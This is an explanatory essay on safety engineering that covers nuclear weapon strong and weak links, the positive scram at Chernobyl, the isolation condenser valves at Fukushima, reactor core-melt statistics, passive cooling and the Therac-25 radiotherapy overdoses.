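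In the late 1960s, Sandia's safety engineers began burning and crushing components to see how the parts would behave. Their predecessors had assumed that soldered joints would melt in a fire and break the circuit, and that a short circuit to the casing would make the weapon a dud. Neither assumption was reliable, because circuit boards melted and made new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could end up touching. Plummer and Greenwood call the old approach a "fatal flaw" because it relied on the accident to create a safety device out of charred insulation. The engineers collected the scorched parts in a "burned board room" and took managers and defence officials to see them.

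By 1972, Sandia had developed a new design based on three principles. The first, isolation, means enclosing the parts needed for a nuclear explosion in a barrier that keeps out electricity and other energy. The barrier has an opening so that the weapon can still be used, and a rugged mechanical switch called a strong link blocks energy from passing through the opening until someone intends to use the weapon.

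Incompatibility means that the strong link opens only in response to a signal that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. The old switch needed only 28 volts, whereas a strong link needs a particular pattern of pulses. Plummer and Greenwood say that the pattern often has 24 steps. With two possible pulses at each step, a random sequence would have a 1 in 2²⁴ chance of matching, or about 1 in 17 million. But electrical faults aren't random and may repeat, so engineers also have to choose patterns that don't resemble the signals a damaged aircraft might generate. Most strong links allow only one attempt, because a wrong pulse locks the switch against further pulses.

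According to Weaver, the weapon does not hold the pattern until the crew deliberately arms it. The pattern is therefore a much better sign of human intention than a fall. Weapons with the new design normally have two strong links. One of them still depends on the motion of a proper flight, but that motion is no longer enough by itself.

The third principle, inoperability, deals with fires that would breach the barrier. Designers take a part that the weapon needs in order to explode and deliberately make it fragile. This weak link is often a capacitor that stores the energy for the detonators. In an example from Donnell's slides, the capacitor fails at 300°F (about 150°C), while the strong link holds until 1,100°F (about 590°C). The weapon is therefore permanently broken before the fire can open a path through the barrier. Wolfgang compares this to a fire sprinkler, in which a small tube has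 to melt long before the steel around it does.

A stopped train is safe and can start again, but a nuclear weapon in a severe fire is made safe by being permanently disabled. This is acceptable because nobody needs the weapon to work afterwards. In a severe accident, designers can therefore give up on the weapon "always" working to secure its "never" detonating by accident. The rules explicitly allow this. Donnell defines an abnormal environment as one in which the weapon must remain safe but need not remain reliable.

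The method works only if the weak link fails before the strong link. In the earliest version, the capacitor that served as the weak link was not always next to the strong link, so a hot spot could damage the strong link while the capacitor still worked. Later designs improved on this, but engineers sometimes lacked the space to put a separate weak link near each strong link.

### Targets too strict to test

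Before 1968, agencies calculated risk differently. Some estimated the chance of a nuclear explosion once an accident had happened, while others included the chance of the accident itself. It was also unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime. An early Defense Department study had proposed accepting up to a 1 in 125 chance per year of an atomic bomb exploding by accident, on the theory that the public would tolerate such accidents about as often as major natural disasters.

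Carl Walske, the senior Pentagon official for nuclear weapons, replaced these methods with two limits in 1968. In normal storage and handling, the probability of a nuclear explosion before the weapon receives its arming signal must not exceed 1 in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an accident, it must not exceed 1 in a million for each weapon exposed. Under the standard, anything above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT is a nuclear explosion.

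The accident limit applies to each weapon in an accident, so a crash involving four bombs counts as four exposures. It does not limit how often accidents happen. A hundred exposures at exactly the limit would carry a combined risk of about 1 in 10,000, so the overall danger still depends on how many weapons the military flies. In *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a House Armed Services Committee panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell cautioned that there was "nothing magic" about such numbers and thought it more important to be confident that weapons met them.

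Tests alone cannot provide that confidence. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a device fails less than once in a million trials, engineers would need about 3 million trials without a single failure, and many of those trials would destroy the device. Wolfgang's own estimate is lower, at tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, but he says even that is more than the factories ever make. Donnell argues that no number of destructive tests would be adequate, because nobody knows what all the possible accidents look like. Even if a weapon survived a thousand identical fires, engineers would not know how it would behave if someone dropped it into the sea afterwards. Donnell therefore says that it is impossible to "test-in" safety, and that designers have to build it in from the start.

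Engineers partly get around this problem by splitting the requirement between two devices. If each strong link fails 1 time in 1,000, two independent ones fail together 1 time in a million, which meets the limit. Showing that one device meets 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without failure instead of 3 million, though that is still a large number for such parts. But if a shared cause accounted for one in ten of each strong link's failures, as in the earlier example of common-cause failure, both would fail together about 1 time in 10,000, which is a hundred times the limit. Weapons therefore usually have two strong links that work by different mechanisms. Weaver concedes that independence gets harder to achieve as a weapon becomes more complex.

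The rest of the confidence comes from physics. A capacitor's melting point stays the same even in an accident that nobody imagined, and sampling weapons in service can check that the factory used the right material. This is more reliable than a guess about charred wiring, though analysts can misjudge physics too. The Drell panel reported that new three-dimensional computer calculations had shown a greater risk of unintended nuclear detonation for some warheads than previously believed. Earlier models had used only two dimensions.

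### Thirty-two accidents and a slow refit

The United States counts 32 accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. None produced even a partial nuclear explosion, but this is limited evidence that the weapons were safe, because the count includes losses and thefts as well as crashes and fires, and some of the early accidents involved bombs without their nuclear cores.

The two worst remaining failures caused contamination. In January 1966, a B-52 collided with its refuelling aircraft above Palomares, in Spain, killing seven people. The ordinary explosive in two of its four bombs went off when they hit the ground and scattered plutonium. American crews shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation to the United States. Two years later, another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, in Greenland, and fire destroyed all four of its bombs. Clean-up crews removed 237,000 cubic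 feet of contaminated ice, snow, water and debris. The Air Force ended its airborne alert the day after the crash, which probably did more to reduce accidents like these than any switch could have.

Switches could not have prevented the contamination at Palomares, because they stop an electrical signal from reaching the detonators, and the impact set off the explosive directly. The blast did not squeeze the cores evenly enough for a nuclear explosion. Later weapons have to meet a formal requirement for this, called one-point safety, which limits the chance of a nuclear explosion to 1 in a million if the explosive goes off at a single point. Keeping the plutonium from scattering requires other measures, chiefly an explosive that is much harder to set off by accident and a fire-resistant casing for the core.

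Fitting the new restraints to existing weapons took decades. In 1974, Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, wrote that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed to be modified or retired. According to Stevens's history, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission responded with "mostly delaying actions". The display of burned components angered some officials, who took it as criticism of how they had managed the stockpile.

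A wider review in the mid-1970s found that nobody could predict at what point any weapon in the stockpile would detonate in certain accidents, or calculate how unsafe a given weapon was. Senior officials decided that more studies and gradual improvement would be enough, since no weapon had yet gone off by accident. The railway at Lac-Mégantic later drew a similar conclusion from its nights without a runaway train. Sandia's staff disagreed with the officials and identified four weapons that needed "time urgent" attention: the B28 and B53 bombs, the Nike-Hercules air-defence missile and the Genie air-to-air rocket. The Defense Department accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979, but the four weapons were still a concern when R. N. Brodie reviewed the programme for Sandia in 1987.

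Brodie acknowledged that the conflict behind these delays would not go away. In a passage quoted by the National Security Archive, he wrote that the perceived need to keep weapons assembled and ready for combat "prevents us from claiming, in an absolute sense, that we take every action" to make them safe. Separating the cores again would have been safer, but the military had given up that protection for speed. As long as it wanted the speed, the weapon's design had to guard against the remaining risk.

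The first weapons with the new electrical design entered service in 1977, but only 52 per cent of the stockpile had it by 1990. The Drell panel called the system relatively simple and inexpensive, and found that modernisation programmes had given priority to military requirements such as more explosive power for a given weight. Official policy was "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", so operational requirements took precedence when the two conflicted. The panel was especially worried about a short-range missile carried by bombers on alert at their bases, where an engine fire or a passing aircraft could have caused an accident involving the missile. Sandia had raised concerns about it since 1974. The Air Force took the missile off alert bombers only in 1990, after the *Washington Post* had publicised the problem, and Defense Secretary Richard Cheney made the ban permanent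 for peacetime at the end of that year.

The panel also questioned the safety of the new W88 warhead for the Trident II submarine missile. Its designers had not used the less sensitive explosive and had placed the warheads close to a rocket motor whose fuel could detonate. Even a modern weapon may have safety features against one kind of accident but not another.

According to Plummer and Greenwood, the oldest weapons still lacked the new kind of strong link in 1998, partly because there was no room inside for it. Refurbishment has since given designers chances to add or improve strong links. Weaver wrote in 2014 that the W76-1 submarine warhead, then in full production, and the planned B61-12 bomb had better strong and weak links than the first generation. But officials had set aside more substantial safety changes to the B61-12 because of the cost and time involved. The United States no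 longer conducts nuclear explosive tests and often has to reuse old nuclear components, which further limits what designers can change.

Specialists at a 2012 workshop were generally not very concerned about the safety of existing American warheads and worried more about cost, command systems and security. Weaver broadly shares their confidence but gives two reasons to keep looking for faults. First, knowledge gets lost. Engineers on the W76-1 had to work out why their predecessors had made certain choices, because many experienced people had left during the years without new designs. Second, new accidents and studies may reveal dangers nobody has noticed, as they did for the engineers of the 1950s and 1960s, most of whom had also believed their designs were safe. Weapons are also still exposed to incidents. In 2008, a maintenance crew investigating a faulty sensor at a missile silo in Wyoming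 discovered that a fire had broken out inside five days earlier without anyone knowing. It had destroyed cables leading to the missile but had not damaged the warhead.

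## Shutting down and cooling a nuclear reactor

A fire that burns out a warhead's weak link permanently disables the weapon. A nuclear reactor is harder to make safe because it keeps producing heat after its operators shut it down.

Inside a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, and each split releases more neutrons, which split more atoms. Operators control this chain reaction with rods that absorb neutrons. An emergency insertion of the rods, called a scram, stops the reaction within seconds in most reactors. But the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive, and their decay keeps producing heat, which the rods cannot stop. This heat is about 6 or 7 per cent of full power just after shutdown, 1.5 per cent an hour later and 0.5 per cent after a day. Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan was a fairly small reactor, but 1.5 per cent of its full power was enough to boil away roughly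 30 tonnes of water an hour.

Reactors need restraints that stop the chain reaction and remove the heat the fuel keeps producing afterwards. The shutdown failed at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in 1986. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors shut down but the cooling failed.

### How Chernobyl's shutdown added power

Engineers describe the state of a chain reaction by its reactivity: power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative. In most power reactors, the reaction needs the cooling water to slow its neutrons, so losing the water stops the reaction, which is a form of inherent safety. Chernobyl's reactors, a Soviet type called the RBMK, used graphite to slow the neutrons. The water mainly absorbed them, so when it boiled into steam, more neutrons were free to split atoms. A rise in power could therefore produce more steam, which would raise the power further.

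The fullest account of the accident is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), in which safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency revised their earlier findings and published those of a Soviet commission. The reactor had 211 control rods, most of which entered the core from above. Nearly all had a length of graphite, called a displacer, hanging beneath the part that absorbed neutrons. When operators raised a rod to leave more neutrons in the core, the displacer kept water from filling the channel and absorbing some of them.

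The graphite displacer was 4.5 metres long and the core was 7 metres high. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below. A shutdown signal sent the rod down. At the top, the absorber entered the core and slowed the reaction. At the bottom, the graphite pushed water out of the channel, which sped the reaction up because the water had been absorbing neutrons. The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second, so the graphite took about three seconds to push out the water. Full insertion took 18 seconds.

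This did little harm as long as enough rods were already partly inserted. Their graphite had already displaced the water at the bottom, and their absorbers began to reduce reactivity as soon as the rods moved. The operating rules required a margin equivalent to at least 15 inserted rods, and operators needed the chief engineer's permission to run with fewer than 26.

On 25 April 1986, the staff were preparing to test whether a turbine that had lost its steam could keep some cooling pumps running while it slowed down. The grid controller made them hold the reactor at half power for much of the day. At reduced power, a by-product called xenon builds up and absorbs neutrons. Soon after midnight, the power dropped unexpectedly to about 30 megawatts, around 1 per cent of the maximum. The operators withdrew more rods to overcome the xenon, but this raised the power to only 200 megawatts instead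 of the planned 700. A calculation after the accident put their margin at 8 rods.

The test began at 1.23 a.m. The Soviet commission found nothing in the first half-minute that required anyone to intervene. Thirty-six seconds into the test, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons the commission could not establish. Three seconds later, alarms registered a dangerously fast rise in power, according to a timeline in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

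By then the top and bottom of the core were behaving almost like two separate reactors, with a heavy buildup of xenon between them. Absorbers entering at the top could do little to stop the surge at the bottom. Calculations cited by the commission show the total power rising about thirtyfold. Fuel broke apart and turned the surrounding water to steam, which added more reactivity. The designers had allowed for two fuel channels bursting at once. When more than two burst, the pressure lifted the reactor's 2,000-tonne cover and jammed the rods about halfway down.

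The explosion killed two workers that night or soon afterwards, and radiation sickness killed another 28 people within months. Estimates of later cancer deaths range from a few thousand to tens of thousands, depending mainly on how researchers account for very small doses spread over millions of people.

Chan and Dastur (1989), in *The Sensitivity of Positive Scram Reactivity to Neutronic Decoupling in the RBMK-1000*, found that inserting the rods reduces reactivity from the start if the neutrons are densest in the middle of the core, but first adds reactivity if they are densest at the top and bottom, as they were at Chernobyl. The amount added is similar across a wide range of top-and-bottom patterns. Chan and Dastur concluded that the shutdown had very probably added some reactivity unless many rods were already in the core, and the later figure of 8 rods suggests that there were not many.

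*A simplified analysis of the Chernobyl accident* (Mercier, Yang and colleagues, 2021) simulated a block of seven fuel channels and two control rods, and compared the multiplication factor, the average number of new splits that each split causes, before and just after the rods started down. The factor fell by 0.34 per cent without xenon but rose by 0.40 per cent with xenon in the upper half of the core. The model has more rods per fuel channel than the real reactor did, and the Soviet commission placed the heaviest xenon in the middle of the core, not the upper half. The result is therefore better evidence that xenon can reverse the rods' effect than of how large the effect was that night.

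### What the designers knew and whom they blamed

Engineers had measured the effect in late 1983, more than two years before the accident, while starting up the Chernobyl reactor that later exploded and another at Ignalina in Lithuania. The reactor's chief designer informed other plants and promised changes to the rods, but did not make them. He also recommended allowing operators to withdraw no more than 150 rods fully, but nobody put this limit into the operating instructions. The commission calculated that the limit would have permitted a margin of only 3 to 5 rods, when the existing minimum was 15. According to the IAEA, many people believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

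An earlier warning came in 1975, when a reactor of the same type at Leningrad had an accident while running with a very low margin. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. The following year, a government commission nevertheless recommended work on a faster shutdown system, which suggests that its members suspected the design. The staff at Chernobyl did not learn what had really happened at Leningrad.

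The slow shutdown was partly deliberate. RBMK stations supplied a large share of the electricity on their grids, and inserting the rods rapidly would cut off that supply. For most emergencies, the design documents therefore ruled out rapid insertion in favor of a controlled reduction to a lower power. The designers of nuclear weapons faced a similar conflict, but a reactor's shutdown system exists only for safety. After the accident, Soviet engineers developed a system that inserted its rods in 2.5 seconds.

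At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts attributed the accident to "an extremely improbable combination of violations of instructions and operating rules". They did not mention the defect in the rods. The IAEA's advisers found the Soviet account plausible and largely repeated it. By 1992, the advisers had learned that several of the supposed violations had not broken any rules. The regulations allowed operation below 700 megawatts and let the staff switch off the emergency cooling system with the chief engineer's approval. Switching it off had not affected the accident.

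The low margin broke a rule, but the operators had no gauge that showed the margin. A computer about 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it. The staff also thought the limit was there to help them spread power evenly through the core. An article in Nuclear Engineering International that defends the operators says no document told them that a low margin could make the shutdown system increase the reactor's power. It argues that the reactor would have exploded if they had cancelled the test and simply shut it down. The article is partisan, but the Soviet commission reached a similar provisional conclusion, that from about half past midnight nobody could have used the emergency shutdown without damaging the core.

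The IAEA's advisers still considered some of the operators' actions "most ill judged", especially changing the test on the spot when the reactor was not in the planned condition. They also pointed out that with so many rods fully withdrawn, the shutdown would have been too slow even if the rods had been sound. But the shutdown system worked worst after people had made mistakes, which is the situation such systems exist to handle.

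The cause of the surge remains uncertain. The commission identified pressing the button as the initiating event. The institute that had designed the reactor, and so had an obvious interest in finding other causes, calculated that the rods alone could not have destroyed the core and looked for additional causes such as failing pumps. However, the calculations are extremely sensitive to their inputs. In one set, changing the initial distribution of power by up to 20 per cent changed the number of critically overheated fuel assemblies from 5 to 40.

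The main rival explanation is that water began to boil at the bottom of the core as four of the eight pumps slowed during the test. Mercier and colleagues also consider this possible. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge of the test, rejected a pump breakdown as a cause in a reply published by Nuclear Engineering International, but ordinary slowing could have increased the boiling without one. If the boiling came first, the operators may have pressed the shutdown button in response to a real emergency, which the rods then made worse. The rods needed redesigning in either case, but the restraint started the accident only if the operators pressed the button before the boiling began.

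### Fukushima: safety valves that blocked the cooling

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 struck Fukushima Daiichi at 2.46 p.m. The three operating reactors shut down automatically as designed, according to the US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014). The earthquake also cut the plant off from the electricity grid, but emergency diesel generators started within about a minute.

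Unit 1 had two isolation condensers to remove its remaining heat. Steam from the reactor rises into tubes inside each condenser's water tank, where it condenses, and the water flows back to the reactor by gravity. The condensers need no pumps and were designed to work for about eight hours without outside power or extra water. Both started automatically at 2.52 p.m. They cooled the reactor so quickly that the operators stopped them after 11 minutes. The operators then used only one condenser, train A, opening and closing a single valve to control the cooling. They last closed the valve at 3.34 p.m.

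Less than three minutes later, a tsunami flooded the building and knocked out the diesel generators and batteries. Unit 1 lost the alternating current from the generators and the direct current from the batteries.

The condensers' pipes passed through the wall of the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. If a pipe had broken outside, the reactor could have lost its cooling water and released radioactive steam. Designers had given each condenser four isolation valves and a circuit that detected the rush of steam through a break. If the circuit lost power, it sent the same signal as it would for a broken pipe, commanding all four valves to close.

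Closing the condenser's valves is the safe response to a leak, because it keeps water in the reactor and radioactivity out of the building, but it is dangerous if the condenser is the only cooling left. Designers face the same choice when they decide whether the lock on an exit or a strongroom should open if the power fails. At Unit 1, the designers gave priority to stopping leaks, which was reasonable as long as other cooling systems still worked. But the flood cut power to those systems and to the leak detector at the same time.

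The valves were also less fail-safe than a spring-closed fire door, because electric motors had to close them, which took 20 to 30 seconds. The two valves outside the containment used direct current and the two inside used alternating current, so how far each one moved depended on the order in which the water reached the electrical cabinets.

Investigators disagree about the result. A Japanese government inquiry concluded that the two inner valves on train A had almost closed. A parliamentary inquiry replied that this was impossible, because a working alternating-current supply would have kept the direct-current circuits powered. It suggested instead that hydrogen from the overheated core had blocked the condenser's tubes. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014) found that the government's sequence was possible, because the detector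 and the valve motors drew power from different cabinets and a flood could have disabled the detector first. The regulator judged that the outer valves had closed and that the inner valves on train B had probably stayed open, but it could not decide about the inner valves on train A.

*Reflections and Lessons from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2017), a report by a Science Council of Japan working group and not the council's official opinion, agrees with the government inquiry about train A. The National Research Council also thinks that train's valves inside the containment closed most of the way. Nobody can be certain until someone inspects them.

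No condenser was running when the flood came, because the operators had closed the control valve at 3.34. The flood kept them from restarting one. The working group says that valves designed to stay in position could have given Unit 1 about eight more hours, but somebody would still have had to reopen the control valve. It also suggests that a portable battery might have restarted train B, if that condenser's inner valves had in fact stayed open.

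Some direct-current power returned at about 6 p.m. Operators found the outer valves closed, opened both on train A at 6.18 and noticed steam coming out. Seven minutes later they closed one again, for reasons that remain unclear, and did not tell the plant's emergency centre. TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, told the working group that in routine tests it opened the valves one at a time so that no steam would flow, so the staff probably had little idea how a working condenser should look or sound. It was 11.50 p.m. before the emergency centre fully understood that Unit 1's condenser was not working, and by then fuel was probably melting.

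Unit 2 had a different cooler, with a pump driven by the reactor's own steam and valves designed to stay in position if they lost power. It ran for about 70 hours, but this depended on timing as well as design. The cooler had switched itself off at 3.28 because the water level was high, and an operator restarted it at 3.39, two minutes before the last generator failed. If the power had failed a few minutes sooner, the same design would have left the cooler off.

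The extra time did not save Unit 2, because the staff could not get another supply of water into the reactor before the cooler stopped. The reactors also damaged one another. A hydrogen explosion at Unit 1 cut cables workers had laid to restore power at Unit 3, and an explosion at Unit 3 closed a valve the staff needed to relieve pressure at Unit 2. Such unplanned interactions are central to the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents.

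The cores of all three reactors melted. More than 100,000 people left their homes, and the strain of evacuation and interrupted medical care contributed to many deaths, mostly among the elderly. Nobody died of acute radiation sickness.

### How often reactor cores melt

In 1988, the IAEA's safety advisers proposed that existing power reactors should suffer severe core damage less than about once in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), and new ones less than once in 100,000. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses 1 in 10,000 as a guide.

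Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, is usually counted with Chernobyl and Fukushima as a core-melt accident. In 1979, its emergency cooling started automatically, but operators cut it back because a misleading instrument reading suggested that the reactor had too much water. About half the core melted, but the containment held nearly all the radioactivity. This shows why core melts and major releases need separate targets.

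The world's power reactors accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years from the 1950s to the end of 2024. In that time, three accidents melted the cores of five reactors. That is about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, or one melted core per 4,000. Both rates are worse than the target for existing plants, which is one per 10,000, but the evidence is thin. If every reactor had exactly met the target, the expected number of accidents would have been two, and chance alone would have produced three or more about a third of the time. Three accidents are statistically consistent with a true rate anywhere between about one per 2,300 and one per 32,000 reactor-years.

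Counting by reactor makes the record look more informative than it is, because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, but counting by accident gives three ruined reactors the same weight as one. Which accidents to count is also debatable. The record would be worse if it included several early power reactors where part of the fuel melted, such as Fermi 1 in the United States in 1966 and two at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980.

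Defenders of Western reactors object to including Chernobyl because its design was so different. Without the RBMKs, there were two accidents in a little over 19,000 reactor-years, which is close to the target. This is a fair comparison for assessing a Western reactor. But every serious accident has some unusual feature, and analysts who exclude each accident for that reason will always end up with a good record.

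Past rates may also be a poor guide to reactors in use today, because operators changed equipment and training after each accident. Calculated risks of core damage avoid that problem, but they cover only the causes included in the calculation and can leave out whole categories of danger. Inquiries cited by the Science Council of Japan found that, before 2011, Japanese preparations for severe accidents dealt with faults that began inside the plant and neglected earthquakes and tsunamis.

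### Cooling without pumps or outside power

Newer designs rely more on passive cooling, which uses gravity, evaporation and the tendency of hot fluids to rise. Unit 1's condensers already worked on this principle in 1971. Designers have since extended passive cooling to more kinds of accident and tried to remove the weaknesses around it.

The American AP1000, for example, can cool its core for 72 hours without pumps, diesel generators or action by the operators. It has run commercially in China since 2018. If the normal cooling fails, hot water from the reactor rises to a heat exchanger in a large tank, cools and sinks back to the core. The water in the tank eventually boils, and the steam condenses on the inside of the steel containment and drains back for reuse. Water from a tank on the roof runs down the outside of the containment, and a natural draught of air carries the heat away.

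The AP1000 also avoids the conflict between containing leaks and cooling the reactor that caused trouble at Fukushima. Its heat exchanger is inside the containment building, which is designed to hold any leak from the pipes. Designers therefore did not need valves that shut off the heat exchanger whenever a leak detector lost power. The valves that start the flow open if they lose power or compressed air, so either failure starts the cooling.

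Passive cooling still depends on equipment. Some AP1000 valves open with a small explosive charge, which needs battery current to fire. The tanks must contain water, the pipes must be intact and the air passages must be clear. After three days, somebody must refill the roof tank, using supplies and small pumps kept on site or brought from elsewhere. The forces that move the water are also weaker than a pump's, so a pocket of gas can stop the flow. The parliamentary inquiry believed this had happened in Unit 1's condenser.

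Cooling can interfere with shutdown. The American company NuScale designed a small reactor that relies on natural circulation and uses boron dissolved in its water to absorb neutrons. In 2020, advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned that passive cooling could restart the chain reaction. When the water boils, the boron stays behind, so the steam condenses into water with very little boron. The chain reaction could restart if enough of this water collected and then flowed into the core. NuScale changed the design to keep the water mixed.

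The AP1000's designers estimate its risk of core damage at about 1 in 2 million per reactor-year, far below the target for new plants. They based the estimate on calculations and tests of individual parts. AP1000s have run for only a few dozen reactor-years, far too few to test the estimate.

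## The Therac-25, where software replaced physical interlocks

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), used software for safety functions that physical interlocks had performed in earlier machines. When AECL calculated the new machine's risks in 1983, it left out programming errors. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses.

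No official body investigated the accidents as a series. Leveson and Turner pieced together the standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. They had little direct information about how AECL developed its software.

### What the machine had to prevent

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons into a narrow, intense beam. Doctors used the electrons directly on tumours near the skin. For deeper tumours, the machine fired the electrons at a metal target, which produced X-rays.

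A turntable carried the equipment for both treatments. In the electron position, magnets spread the beam to make it safe. In the X-ray position, the target sat in the beam's path with a cone-shaped filter behind it. The filter evened out the X-rays but absorbed so many that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much beam current as electron treatment. In the third position, a mirror and an ordinary light showed the staff where the beam would land, and the beam itself was supposed to stay off. The main danger was that the high-current beam would come on while the turntable was in the electron or mirror position.

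On the earlier Therac-20, hardware prevented this. AECL and a French company, CGR, had based it on a machine that worked without a computer, and added one mainly for convenience. Independent circuits monitored the spreading of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks checked the rest of the machine. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and decided not to include all of these devices. Three small switches signalled the turntable's position to the computer, and the program controlled whether the beam could come on.

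A single programmer had written the software over several years, starting from the code of an older machine. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained under questioning that this meant 2,700 hours of use.

### Six overdoses

A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). The doses below are estimates because nobody could measure what the patients received.

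| Date and place | Estimated dose (rads) | Harm | Software fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Unknown |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer | Unknown, possibly the counter |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Lower than in 1987 | Skin ulcer and grafts; survived | Unknown |
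| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died after five months | Fast editing |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | 4,000 to 25,000 | Brain damage; died after three weeks | Fast editing |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died after three months, already terminally ill | The counter |

In the first Tyler accident, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's documents explained only as "dose input 2". Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that AECL had expected such messages to appear only during its own development work. The display also showed a dose of only 6 units out of 202, because the beam had overwhelmed the instruments that measured it. So the operator pressed "P" for "proceed", as she did after most stoppages, and the machine fired again. The patient was getting up from the table to find help when the second dose hit him. The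 operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

Staff constantly used the "P" key to override stoppages. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 low-dose stoppages on some days, nearly all harmless. The program allowed five restarts before it required a full reset, and at Hamilton the operator used all five while the display read "no dose". Operators had also been told in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

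The software contained a restraint against high doses, but it cut off the beam only after three high readings in a row. This took 0.3 seconds, long enough to deliver a lethal dose.

### A quick correction and a counter that reached zero

The operator at Tyler had typed "x" for X-ray out of habit when the prescription called for electrons. She moved the cursor up, changed the letter to "e" and pressed return through the remaining entries. One part of the program used this setting to move the turntable. A second part used it to set the beam current, then spent about eight seconds adjusting the magnets that steer the beam. The second part should have checked for corrections throughout those eight seconds, but a coding mistake made it stop checking after the first of several short waits.

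If the operator finished her correction within the eight seconds, the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam stayed at its X-ray settings, and the program did not check that the two matched. Programmers call this kind of error a race condition, meaning that the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Only a fast typist could trigger it, so experienced staff were more likely to do so than beginners.

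After the first accident at Tyler, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce it at will. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him how fast to type.

A fault in the software's turntable check caused the second Yakima accident. While the machine was getting ready, the program repeatedly ran a set-up routine that used a number to record whether the turntable still needed checking. Zero meant that no check was necessary. The routine added one to this number on each pass instead of setting it to a fixed nonzero value. The number was stored in one byte of memory, which can hold no number above 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check.

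The operator at Yakima had put the turntable in the mirror position to line up the patient. He gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable back, just as the number reached zero. The beam came on at full energy with neither the target nor the spreading magnets in its path. AECL corrected the fault by making the routine store a fixed number.

Ordinary testing could easily have missed this. If each press of the button fell on a random pass, a tester who pressed it 100 times would have about a two-in-three chance of never hitting the bad one. Edward Miller, the FDA official who handled the case, concluded that testing was unlikely to reveal every error that depended on such precise timing, and that designers therefore had to keep such errors from causing a catastrophe.

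### The same fault in the Therac-20

AECL had reused some of the Therac-20's routines in the Therac-25, and both machines contained the fault behind the Tyler deaths. Nobody knew this until after the accidents. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on a Therac-20, fuses blew and breakers tripped as often as three times a week whenever a new class arrived, then the problem stopped for months. Leveson and Turner recount that the centre's physicist, Frank Borger, heard about Tyler, experimented with the controls, and found that certain ways of editing the settings blew the fuses. He traced this to the same error. It had been only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because the machine's protective circuits kept the beam from coming on when the error occurred.

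The same software mistake killed two people on the Therac-25 and blew fuses on the Therac-20, and the relevant difference was the Therac-20's independent hardware interlocks. Accident records seldom offer such a close comparison. The interlocks had also hidden the mistake, since a blown fuse looks like an electrical problem. As with the hand brakes and the compressor at Lac-Mégantic, the Therac-20's years of safe treatment were evidence only about the software and the interlocks together, so they no longer applied when AECL reused the code without the interlocks.

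One comparison cannot show that hardware is always better. In December 1990, an accelerator at a hospital in Zaragoza, Spain, returned to service after a faulty repair and injured at least 27 patients, 11 of whom died from overexposure. Software can also make checks that a simple switch can't. The Therac-25 compared the settings staff had made by hand with the prescription they had typed, and would not start treatment if the two differed. Its weakness was that the same program controlled the beam and checked that it was safe, so a single error could make both fail. A second program to do the checking might have helped, provided its author did not make the same mistakes.

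### Tiny probabilities and repeated assurances

AECL's 1983 safety analysis was a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The analysis assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it excluded any that remained. The tree included the computer only as hardware that might break down. AECL gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 1 in 100 billion and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 in a billion, without justifying either number.

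The actual risk was almost certainly thousands of times higher than these figures, whether AECL meant them per treatment or per hour of use. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients in two years. If all eleven Therac-25s treated that many, at a guess of about 25 sessions per patient, they gave roughly 140,000 treatments, and six overdoses would be about one in 23,000.

The company was just as confident after the accidents began. When the physicist at Marietta asked whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading them, AECL's engineers said it could not. After the Hamilton accident, they suspected one of the turntable's switches but couldn't reproduce the failure. AECL redesigned the switch system and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. It also told the FDA that it could not be firm about the cause.

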